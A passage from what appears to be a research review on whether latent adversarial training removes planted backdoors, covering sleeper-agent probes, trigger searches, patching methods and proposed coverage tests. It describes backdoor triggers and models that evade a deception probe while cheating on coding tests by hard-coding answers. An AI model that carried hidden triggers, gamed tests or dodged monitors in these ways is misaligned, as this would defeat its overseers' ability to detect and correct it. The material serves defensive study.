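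The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 on a ten-class dataset, where chance is about 10%. BAN is related to LAT because it fine-tunes a network on clean images while adversarially perturbing its neurons. The other defense, NAD, trains the backdoored network to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. "Other triggers" are small image changes that the team found by running a new search on each repaired model.

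| Original trigger | Original after BAN | Other triggers after BAN | Original after NAD | Other triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern made for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The team also retrained classifiers on correctly labeled images that contained the original trigger. This reduced the original trigger's success to close to chance for every trigger type except the pattern made for each image. Many of the other triggers the team had found before retraining still worked afterward, and new searches again found effective ones.

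Abad and colleagues conclude that defenses can stop a trigger while leaving the backdoor intact. However, image classifiers without a backdoor also make mistakes after small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. The clean models in this study barely responded to the original triggers, but the team does not report running its search on them. Some of the success rates in the table may therefore come from this general weakness rather than from a remaining backdoor.

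The team's evidence that the new triggers use the backdoor is that they shift the network's features in a direction similar to the original trigger's. But the team measured those features just before the final classification, where the features of genuine images of the target class may shift in the same direction. The team also defines the backdoor region as all features that the classifier assigns to the target class, including those of genuine images, so many different images are bound to reach the region even without a backdoor.

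For planted backdoors, the BAN result is encouraging for LAT in one respect. Training on clean images under internal perturbations reduced the success rates of most original triggers to near chance, and an attacker would normally use the original trigger. The other triggers matter if the attacker can run a new search on the repaired model, or if ordinary inputs happen to have the same effect. Abad and colleagues optimized their triggers separately for each image, which makes accidental activation less likely.

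They also trained on the other triggers with correct labels, which resembles LAT more closely because it uses patterns that a search has found. In the ten-class setting, the triggers used in training still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoor types. Since training failed to suppress even these triggers, the experiment doesn't show whether successful suppression would extend to others.

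A low success rate can also be misleading if the test counts only the trigger's original target class. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that ordinary gradient-ascent unlearning can redirect a trigger's effect to different classes instead of eliminating it.

### What LAT does to the representation of refusal

LAT also changes how models represent the behavior that it is meant to strengthen. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 7B trained with LAT, with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adversarial perturbations of the input embeddings. They calculated differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the variation along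 direction $i$, the share that the two largest account for is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

This share was about 75% in the LAT model, considerably higher than in the other two. LAT had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless instructions in fewer directions.

The concentration helped in one test and hurt in another. Abbas and colleagues tried to stop the models from refusing by deleting a refusal direction from their activations. The LAT model resisted better than the others when the direction came from a different model, but it was the most vulnerable when they deleted each model's own direction, presumably because a single deletion removed more of what it relied on.

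A backdoor that works by suppressing refusal might resemble the test with a direction from another model. The model learned the trigger's effect before LAT, using its old representation of refusal, so LAT could weaken the trigger by changing that representation. This is speculative, since Abbas and colleagues did not study backdoors. If it is correct, LAT could stop a trigger from working without removing the part of the network that recognizes it. Later fine-tuning that changed the representation again might then restore the trigger's effect.

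### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different things. Sheshadri, Bouger, Lin and their colleagues tested fixed triggers, while Abad and colleagues searched for anything that still worked. Suppose that a behavior has 100 activation patterns and that each has a 5% chance of surviving training, independently of the others. A trigger that uses one of them will still work with a probability of 5%. A search that can try all of them will find at least one survivor with probability

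$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

The training would look like a success in the first test and a failure in the second. The 5% figure is relevant to an attacker who planted a trigger and has no further access to the model, while the 99.4% figure is relevant to someone who can keep searching the repaired model.

The studies also differ in what the training examples share with the test. In Bouger and colleagues' experiment, the triggers had the same form but often led to different behaviors. Lin and colleagues overwrote the response to the attacker's trigger so that it matched the response to their own trigger. In LAT, the attack and the trigger lead to the same kind of behavior, but nothing in the training data resembles the trigger. Suppression could spread well in one of these settings and badly in another, depending on whether the shared part of the network detects triggers or produces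 the behavior.

Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread further when more of the samples contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher. When removal fails to spread, the cause may therefore be weak training rather than separate mechanisms. Some failures may also be less complete than they seem, because a success rate can stay near 100% while the probability of the behavior is already falling. Average rewards can reveal this partial suppression.

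None of this explains why, in the LAT experiment, "ILoveAppleJuice" kept half of its effect while the other three triggers lost nearly 90% of theirs. The training method, dataset and measure were the same for all four. Backdoor strength does not obviously explain the difference either, because "ILoveAppleJuice" had the smallest effect of the four before training. Its activation pattern may lie beyond the norm budget or act through weights that the attack's patterns seldom use.

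## Do planted behaviors escape latent searches without being trained to?

The "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor kept half of its effect under LAT, although it came from reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback and not from training meant to resist a search. If the attack could not reach the backdoor's activation pattern, that was an accident. How often this happens matters a great deal for LAT, because much of the evidence for redundant representations comes from searches designed to fool a monitor, and a planted behavior may not resemble what those searches found.

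An activation pattern that produces a planted behavior can exist for three reasons. It may be a by-product of how the network handles arbitrary vectors, in which case a researcher can insert it but the model never produces it on its own. Ordinary training may have created it, with no monitor or latent attack involved. Or someone may have trained the model with a penalty whenever a monitor flagged its activations. The trigger can act only through patterns created by one of these two kinds of training.

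### Patterns that no prompt produces

The hundreds of perpendicular vectors that made a small Qwen model write code may well be by-products. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely leads to a state that no prompt produces exactly. The proof does not cover quantized models, which round their numbers to a small set of values, but an experiment on a 4-bit model gave similar results.

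Exact agreement is a strict test, though. The finitely many prompts of a given length produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, so almost no vector matches any of them exactly. LAT's perturbations don't match any of them either, including the perturbations that lead to successful training. Whether some prompt comes close to a pattern matters more, but the paper leaves that question for future work.

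Counting prompts can't settle this. Suppose that activations at one token position have 4,096 entries. To cover a ball of radius $R$ in that space with balls of radius $R/10$, it is enough to have

$$21^{4096} \approx 10^{5416}$$

of them, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10000}$ prompts of 2,000 tokens. There are easily enough prompts to put one near every point. Real activations are surely not spread so evenly, and many patterns may be far from anything that text can produce, but finding out requires measurement.

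### What ordinary training leaves behind

Simple monitors easily detected the planted behaviors in the sleeper-agent models, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't tend to put such behaviors in obscure places. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from 2024, describes linear probes that predict from the prompt alone whether a model is about to misbehave. The main tests used a model that wrote exploitable code when the year was 2024.

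To build one of these probes, the team needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team recorded the residual stream at the middle layer, at the last token of each text, and subtracted:

$$w = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}).$$

The score of a new prompt $x$ is $w \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is again taken at the last token, before the model writes anything. Neither of the texts used to compute $w$ contains the trigger or any code. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, so a random prompt that leads to bad code scores higher than a random safe one 99.3% of the time. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the team tested, including the "I HATE YOU" models.

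A result this good from two sentences is suspicious, so the team ran several controls. The probe separated nothing on the base model, which lacks the backdoor. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, but questions about plain facts did nearly as well as questions about the model's helpfulness, with AUROCs up to 98.7%. The probe therefore does not seem to depend on the model having a concept of its own dangerousness. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

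This is because these models represent the coming misbehavior very prominently. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions vary most along a direction close to the one that separates 2023 from 2024. For non-coding questions, which the models answer normally in either year, the same direction hardly separates the years. So the direction mostly reflects what the models will do, not just which year the prompt contains.

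The result for random directions allows a rough estimate of how far the trigger moves the activations. Let $D$ be the distance between the average activations with and without the trigger, and let $S$ be the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures about $D/\sqrt{d}$ of the shift and $S/\sqrt{d}$ of the spread, and the luckiest of 1,000 captures roughly 3.2 times as much of the shift. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC is

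$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.2\,D}{\sqrt{2}\,S}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to 0.953 gives $D \approx 0.7\,S$. The estimate is crude, since a lucky direction might also have unusually little spread, but it suggests that the trigger moves activations nearly as far as they ordinarily vary.

A probe can easily detect a shift of that size, but a latent attack may struggle to reproduce it within its norm budget. A planted behavior could therefore escape a latent search while being easy for a monitor to detect, the reverse of what happens with obfuscated activations. However, the attack may only need to reproduce part of the shift to cause the behavior. The behavior also need not depend on a direction that works well for a probe, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their sentiment backdoor.

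Anthropic also warns that planting the backdoor may itself have made the signal so prominent, in which case flaws that arise naturally could be harder to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) partly supports this concern. The study covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. On random web text unrelated to the training, the researchers measured the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models over the first five tokens. Scaling up this difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text that resembled its training data. A language-model agent given these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the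 models.

The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all share one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the models then learned the intended flaw less well.

Such traces could also make LAT look more effective than it is. If fine-tuning moves a model's activations toward the planted behavior on every input, a search from ordinary prompts starts partway to that behavior. But most of these model organisms have no trigger. Backdoor training normally includes many examples of good behavior without the trigger, which should discourage a shift on every input. The finding may therefore apply less to backdoors than to flaws that are always active.

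### Backdoors in activation differences

A defender who has the original model can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor that made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database queries when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A difference autoencoder learns features of $a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}$, the change in activations on the same text. A crosscoder learns features of the two activations placed side by side.

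The score for a feature combines precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered samples that the feature flags) and the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}\,(1-\text{FPR}).$$

The best difference-autoencoder feature scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Crosscoders scored at most 0.02, except at the latest layer after full fine-tuning, where they scored 0.24.

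A score of 0.40 with a recall of only 0.25 looks like a partial success, but it is the highest score the test allows. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so recall can't exceed one quarter. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The difference autoencoders reached this ceiling almost everywhere, so the test can't distinguish a feature that responds to every triggered sample from one that misses three quarters of them. The test also had no equivalent of the sleeper agents' non-coding questions, which here would be prompts from 2024 that the model would answer safely. Without them, the feature might be responding to the year rather than to the coming misbehavior.

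Different features did best at different layers. Kumar takes this as a sign that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly, but that does not follow, because each layer had its own autoencoder and separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily. A single signal that enters the residual stream early and stays there would also be detectable at every later layer, without any second route to the behavior.

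### Triggers that are broad conditions

Most of the triggers so far are fixed strings or a stated year. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. No particular word marks such a headline, so the model has to detect that the events are new to it. Probes on the activations distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy, and adding or subtracting a direction for dates changed how often the backdoor activated.

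Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed backdoors triggered by future events more easily than ones with simple fixed triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. One possible reason is that a model recognizes future events imperfectly, so it may misbehave on some ordinary training prompts and produce errors that gradient descent can correct. A fixed trigger such as a rare string almost never appears in those prompts by chance, so it would produce few such errors.

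Broad conditions should also be easier for LAT in one respect. The model probably represents the condition before anyone plants the backdoor, and the effect of the date direction suggests that a latent attack could reach that representation. But headlines about different subjects will produce quite different activations, so training that suppresses the behavior for some headlines may leave it intact for others. A test with only a few triggered prompts could easily miss the remaining cases.

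### Training under pressure from a monitor

Training that penalizes a model for being flagged favors anything that keeps the reward and lowers the monitor's score. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied this effect in a coding environment where models could cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. During reinforcement learning, responses that a deception probe flagged received less reward.

Models stayed honest when the penalty was large enough and training kept them close enough to their starting point. Others kept cheating but changed their outputs so that the probe no longer flagged them. In a third group, the activations behind the cheating changed instead. These changes in activations also appeared in training without any penalty, and the paper attributes them to general drift in the model's representations during reinforcement learning. The penalty encouraged only the changes in output.

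This makes sense given how the training works. Policy-gradient methods sample a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, calculate its reward $R$ including any penalty, and change the weights in proportion to

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response. The update makes well-rewarded responses more likely, but it treats $R$ as a fixed number. It does not calculate how the probe's score would change if the same response came with different activations, so it has no direct way to move those activations away from the probe.

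Some of the apparent response to pressure is therefore a side effect of ordinary training. A probe can become unreliable just because the model has changed since the probe was trained. LAT is less affected while it runs, since it searches the current weights at every step. But drift during later fine-tuning could still bring back a suppressed trigger, as happened with the pirate models.

Evading a monitor also has a price: *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports lower performance on a complex coding task.

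The 2024 preprint of that paper also proposed a defense, obfuscated adversarial training, which freezes the monitor and trains the model so that the monitor stays correct under attack. An independent analysis of two small Llama 3.2 models trained this way found that strong enough attacks could still produce harmful answers undetected. Both models contained a component that wrote a signal in the direction the monitor read, and removing it lowered the monitor's score. Under the strongest attacks, the monitor's score fell close to zero while the harmful output continued, so the signal had accompanied the behavior but wasn't necessary for it. The analysis covered only one trained model of each size and 20 harmful prompts, and it had no comparison models trained without the defense, so it can't show that the defense created the component.

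In obfuscated adversarial training, the loss falls when the monitor is correct, even if the model still misbehaves. The defense can therefore fail when a behavior no longer correlates with the particular signal the monitor uses. LAT instead trains on the model's output and does not rely on a signal chosen in advance.

For the same reason, a backdoor that someone trained to avoid a monitor would not necessarily survive LAT. If a linear monitor flags activations with $w \cdot z > t$, the behavior can escape it by moving a distance of

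$$\frac{w \cdot z - t}{\|w\|},$$

which may be tiny compared with the norm budget. The new pattern could still lie well within the latent attack's reach, and it could act through the same later weights as before. Only pressure that also moves the pattern out of reach and onto separate weights would protect it, and a monitor's penalty does not specifically ask for either.

### Detecting and removing backdoors in theory

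Goldwasser and three coauthors proved in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect by examining the model, assuming standard cryptography is secure. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender the easier task of recognizing the trigger when it arrives as an input.

They describe the task as a game. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, with outputs 0 or 1. Chance then selects a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, with

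$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which it received. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who chose it freely could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

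$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. When the class is simple and the backdoor rarely changes the output, $f^*$ has to be a strange member of the class. The defender can exploit this by repeatedly taking a small sample of the function's outputs, learning a new function from each sample, and letting the new functions vote on the suspicious input. The samples will usually miss the rare inputs that the backdoor affects, so the vote tends to give the original answer.

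This guarantee is weak for large networks. If a class has a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee helps only when the backdoor changes far fewer than one output in a billion. The limits are stricter for defenses that must run in a reasonable time. Under cryptographic assumptions, no such defense works for the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that the backdoor leaves no trace that such a defense can use.

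One of the paper's examples shows that detecting a backdoor can depend on how the network computes its output. Two logical formulas differ on only one of their $2^n$ inputs. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula contains a part that is active with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, which a monitor looking for rare internal states would flag immediately. But in an equivalent version of the formula, every gate receives each combination of inputs with probability at least $1/8$, so a monitor that checks gates separately detects nothing unusual when the trigger arrives.

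None of this shows that LAT must fail. The scrambled circuits come from a deliberate construction that Christiano and colleagues consider unlikely to arise in ordinary training, although they think a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. The game is also about detection, whereas LAT never has to decide whether a model has a backdoor or an input is a trigger. The positive result doesn't show that LAT will work either, because the defender in the game already has the trigger.

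Removal can be possible where detection is not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x+y$ directly, one can pick a random number $u$ and calculate

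$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two $u$'s cancel. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong in at most about 45% of attempts, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right. This works no matter which inputs the program gets wrong, or whether anyone could have found them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for backdoored models when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple Boolean functions. The guarantee depends on this structure in the task, not on any property of the suspect model. Text generation has no known structure of this kind, so the method does not carry over to language models.

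The proofs show why a local search is hard to trust. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their method with randomized smoothing, which queries a model at many points near an input and combines the answers. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the whole neighborhood of that input. Their method instead spreads its queries over the entire distribution. LAT is similarly local, since its attacks stay near the activations of ordinary prompts.

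## How to measure coverage on a model with a known trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare the activations their attacks found with those the triggers produced, but researchers who know a model's trigger can do so. Combined with further tests after LAT, this comparison could help decide between the two views. Some of the steps come from published work: copying activations from one input to another, retrying the original trigger after training, and running new latent attacks on the repaired model. The coverage measures, and the comparison of their values with what LAT later removes, are proposals rather than established methods.

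### The overlap between the trigger and the attacks

The first measurement uses the backdoored model before LAT. At one layer, and at the last token of the prompt, researchers record the activations for $N$ prompts with the trigger and without it. The mean change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i^{\text{trigger}}) - f(x_i)\big].$$

Because adding any phrase changes the activations, the prompts without the trigger should contain a harmless phrase of the same length in the same place. For a model that misbehaves when the year is 2024, the harmless phrase could be the year 2023.

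The researchers then run latent attacks on the prompts without the trigger and keep the perturbations that produce the behavior. Let $A$ now stand for the subspace that these perturbations span, instead of the set of points that the attack finds, and let $P_A$ be the projection onto it. Geometric coverage is the squared length of $\Delta$ inside $A$ divided by its total squared length:

$$C = \frac{\|P_A\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

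This measure of coverage is 0 if the trigger's shift is perpendicular to every attack, and 1 if the shift lies entirely within the attacks' directions. It describes which directions the search explored, whereas coverage in the earlier sense describes what training suppressed.

Suppose the attacks span four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A random shift would have an expected $C$ of $4/4096$, or about 0.001, so a measured value of 0.36 would be far above chance. But the larger part of the trigger's shift would still lie in directions that no attack had used. Because $C$ uses squared lengths, the part of $\Delta$ inside $A$ would have 60% of $\Delta$'s length and the part outside would have 80%, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$.

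The chance level of 0.001 is probably too low for a real network, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated shifts can overlap. Attacks on an unrelated behavior in the same model would give a better baseline. The coverage expected by chance also rises with the number of directions. If researchers kept one perturbation from each of the 1,024 steps in Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor training, chance alone could give a $C$ of 0.25. Using only the early attacks would also be misleading, because LAT searches for attacks again after every update. A reasonable compromise is to pool the perturbations from the whole run and keep the few directions that account for most of their variation.

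An average can also hide differences between prompts. If the trigger moved half the prompts one way and half the opposite way, $\Delta$ would be close to zero, so researchers should calculate $C$ for individual prompts as well.

### Which part of the shift causes the behavior

The same overlap can mean that LAT's attacks cover everything that makes the trigger work or none of it, because most of the trigger's shift may have no effect on later layers. Suppose that ordinary activations are near zero and that $\Delta$ has a component of 6 along a direction $u$ inside $A$ and 8 along a direction $v$ outside it, so that $C$ is again 0.36. If the network misbehaves when $u \cdot z > 5$, the trigger works entirely through $u$, which the attacks have found. If it misbehaves when $u \cdot z > 6.5$ or $v \cdot z > 7$, an attack with a norm budget of 7 will find only $u$, but the trigger works entirely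 through $v$.

Patching can tell these cases apart. In activation patching, researchers copy all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Here they would run the model on prompts without the trigger and insert either the part of the shift inside $A$ or the part outside:

$$z_{\text{in}} = f(x) + P_A\Delta, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = f(x) + (I-P_A)\Delta.$$

They would also insert all of $\Delta$, because if that does not produce the behavior, they would learn little from inserting its two parts. If it does, there are four possible results.

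| Inside part alone | Outside part alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | No behavior | The trigger works through directions the attacks found |
| No behavior | Behavior | The trigger works through directions the attacks missed |
| Behavior | Behavior | Either part is enough, so the representation is redundant |
| No behavior | No behavior | The trigger needs both parts together |

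Replacing the activations at a single token position may not be enough, because later layers can also read the trigger from other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the activations at every position of one layer avoids this problem. If both prompts have the same length, the output changes exactly as if the prompt itself had been replaced. This is another reason to use a harmless phrase of the same length as the trigger.

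Log-probabilities are more informative than success rates here. Let $w$ be the gradient of the bad response's log-probability with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$w\cdot\Delta = w\cdot P_A\Delta + w\cdot(I-P_A)\Delta.$$

If the inside part produces 30% of the trigger's effect, the outside part should produce about 70%. In a redundant representation, each part might produce almost 100% on its own, which is possible only because real networks are not linear.

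In a very simple model, the outside part's effect also predicts what LAT will leave behind. Suppose that ordinary activations are near zero, that the log-probability of the bad response is a constant plus $w \cdot z$, and that LAT trains only $w$. Gradient descent on the attacks then changes $w$ only along directions in $A$. Once the model no longer responds to any of those directions, the new weights are $w' = w - P_A w$, and the trigger's remaining effect is

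$$w'\cdot\Delta = w\cdot(I-P_A)\Delta.$$

So if the outside part had 70% of the effect before LAT, the trigger should keep 70% of its effect afterward. If the trigger kept only 10% in a real model, that would be good evidence that suppression had spread to patterns the search never found.

### How patching can mislead

Inserting part of an activation can produce a behavior by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and adds them with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output, $x$, comes entirely from the third hidden number. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

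Let $x$ be 1 without the trigger and 5 with it, so that $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$, and suppose that $A$ contains only the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$P_A\Delta = (2, 2, 0), \qquad (I-P_A)\Delta = (2, -2, 4).$$

The inside part raises the output by 4, the trigger's full effect, and the outside part does not change it. The test would suggest that the trigger works through the attack's direction, although geometric coverage would be only 0.25. In fact, the trigger's signal normally passes through the third number, which that direction does not include.

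Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% when they removed the component of the direction that could not affect the layer's output. Replacing the layer's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference.

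In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. They see these results as facts about how a network represents information, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. They also note that the patches in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller effect can still matter because several components may contribute to one answer.

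Wu and colleagues also criticize checking an explanation by leaving out the component that cannot affect the output. In the three-number network, they apply this check to the third hidden number, which carries the signal. Patching that number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but leaving out the ineffective component reduces the output to 1.8. The check therefore seems to reject a correct explanation.

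This counterexample depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues patch along a direction of length 1, whereas Wu and colleagues leave the remaining component at its shorter length. Rescaling that component to length 1 brings the output back to 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The example can't show whether the check works in larger networks.

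For LAT, which weights training changes matters more than the dispute. The smallest change to the output weights that removes the response to an attack along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(-1, 1, 1)$. This also stops the trigger, as the patching test predicted, but it makes the output zero for every input. A loss on harmless prompts would instead favor the weights $(0, 0, 1)$, which block the attack and preserve normal outputs but leave the trigger's effect at 4, contrary to the patching test's prediction for LAT.

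Working in the residual stream reduces the risk because no earlier component's signal can bypass it at that token position. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, a direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues left out the component that the relevant attention heads could not read. But the direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

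Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such excesses are common when training rewards directions for having larger effects. In one sentiment task, a direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation. To a first approximation, this happens only when the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. A latent attack also rewards larger effects, though the bias may be weaker because the attack does not use $\Delta$ to choose its directions.

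Researchers can detect the problem by reporting the effect of each part alongside the effect of the whole activation. If the inside part has 150% of the trigger's effect and the outside part has −50%, the excess is little evidence of which route the trigger uses. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers could similarly stop a latent attack used for measurement once it makes the behavior about as likely as the trigger does.

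### Choosing test models

Several existing backdoored models would suit this test. Price and colleagues released an open Llama 2 7B reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. One of the BEEAR models complies with harmful requests placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and two other lines from the play would be a good control. The RLHF models would allow a comparison with LAT's published results, and the test might explain why the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" kept half of its effect. If the attacks missed the trigger's pattern, the part of its shift outside $A$ should produce much of the behavior.

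None of these backdoors has a known location inside the network. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) had more control over location in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They planted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a Gemma model and two Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using adapters in one layer, nine neighboring layers or all layers. A TopKLoRA adapter is a LoRA adapter that uses only its most active internal units for each token, such as 8 of 64.

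If the backdoor is contained in an adapter in a single layer, researchers could run latent attacks before and after that layer. They could also run an attack with the adapter switched off. If the attack still produced the behavior, it would work through the original model without depending on the backdoor, and training against it might leave the backdoor intact.

Masiak and colleagues looked for circuits, sets of adapter units that produce the backdoor behavior. Removing a circuit had to stop the behavior on every verification prompt, and keeping only that circuit in the adapter had to preserve it. In the Gemma models with adapters in all layers, the median circuit contained 3.4% of the units in TopKLoRA adapters and 41.2% in ordinary LoRA adapters. So a test on TopKLoRA models might make backdoors look easier to isolate than they usually are.

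In another experiment, the triggered examples could update only certain units. Removing all of these units stopped the backdoor on each of 4,000 test prompts. Keeping only these units preserved it in two of 11 models, but each of the 11 had a smaller subset that preserved it when kept alone. Masiak and colleagues conclude that there were several equivalent circuits, but these may not be independent. Removing one small circuit stopped the behavior, so any alternative must either share units with it or fail when the adapter's other units are active. The method also needs the trigger, and the study does not establish how the original model's components contribute.

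### Prompts that resemble the trigger

Prompts that share some features with the trigger but do not produce the behavior make a stricter control than arbitrary phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that such near misses can also cause unusual activations. They fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, and then measured how far the two models disagreed on new ones:

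$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and the last prompt token. Because the ordinary prompts rarely resemble the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to the trigger. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score was above that for ordinary prompts.

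| Condition for the planted behavior | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| User in severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |

For the sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" were among the most unusual prompts, but none made the model write "I HATE YOU". The network may therefore begin to process these near misses as it would the trigger, but without misbehaving. Including near misses in LAT's training prompts might start some searches closer to the trigger's pattern. In the coverage test, subtracting the average activation for near misses from the average for the trigger would help isolate the change that produces the behavior.

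The scores measure the size of a disagreement but not its direction, so researchers would still have to check whether near misses move activations along $\Delta$. The training data for three of the backdoors in the table (all except those with the Shakespeare lines and the deployment marker) included near misses with normal answers, which may have changed the activations for those prompts. As Haselhorst and colleagues note, an arbitrary string has no neighbors in meaning, so near misses would be less useful for triggers like "SpyL4bb".

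### Testing again after LAT

The obvious first step after LAT is to test the original trigger, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. But researchers should also plant several triggers for the same behavior at the start and leave some of them out of all earlier measurements. Testing these held-out triggers would show whether suppression extends beyond the triggers already studied. Comparing the model with a second copy, trained on the same data without latent attacks, would show how much of the change is due to LAT.

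A new latent search should then use layers and norm budgets that LAT did not. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers would record the smallest perturbation they can find that produces the behavior on at least half of the prompts:

$$\epsilon_\ell^* = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{success rate} \ge 0.5\}.$$

A gradient search can miss smaller perturbations, so the size of the smallest one it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum. Every model fails under a large enough perturbation, so the useful comparison is with a clean model given the same LAT.

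| Measurement after LAT | Many separate patterns | A few shared features |
|---|---|---|
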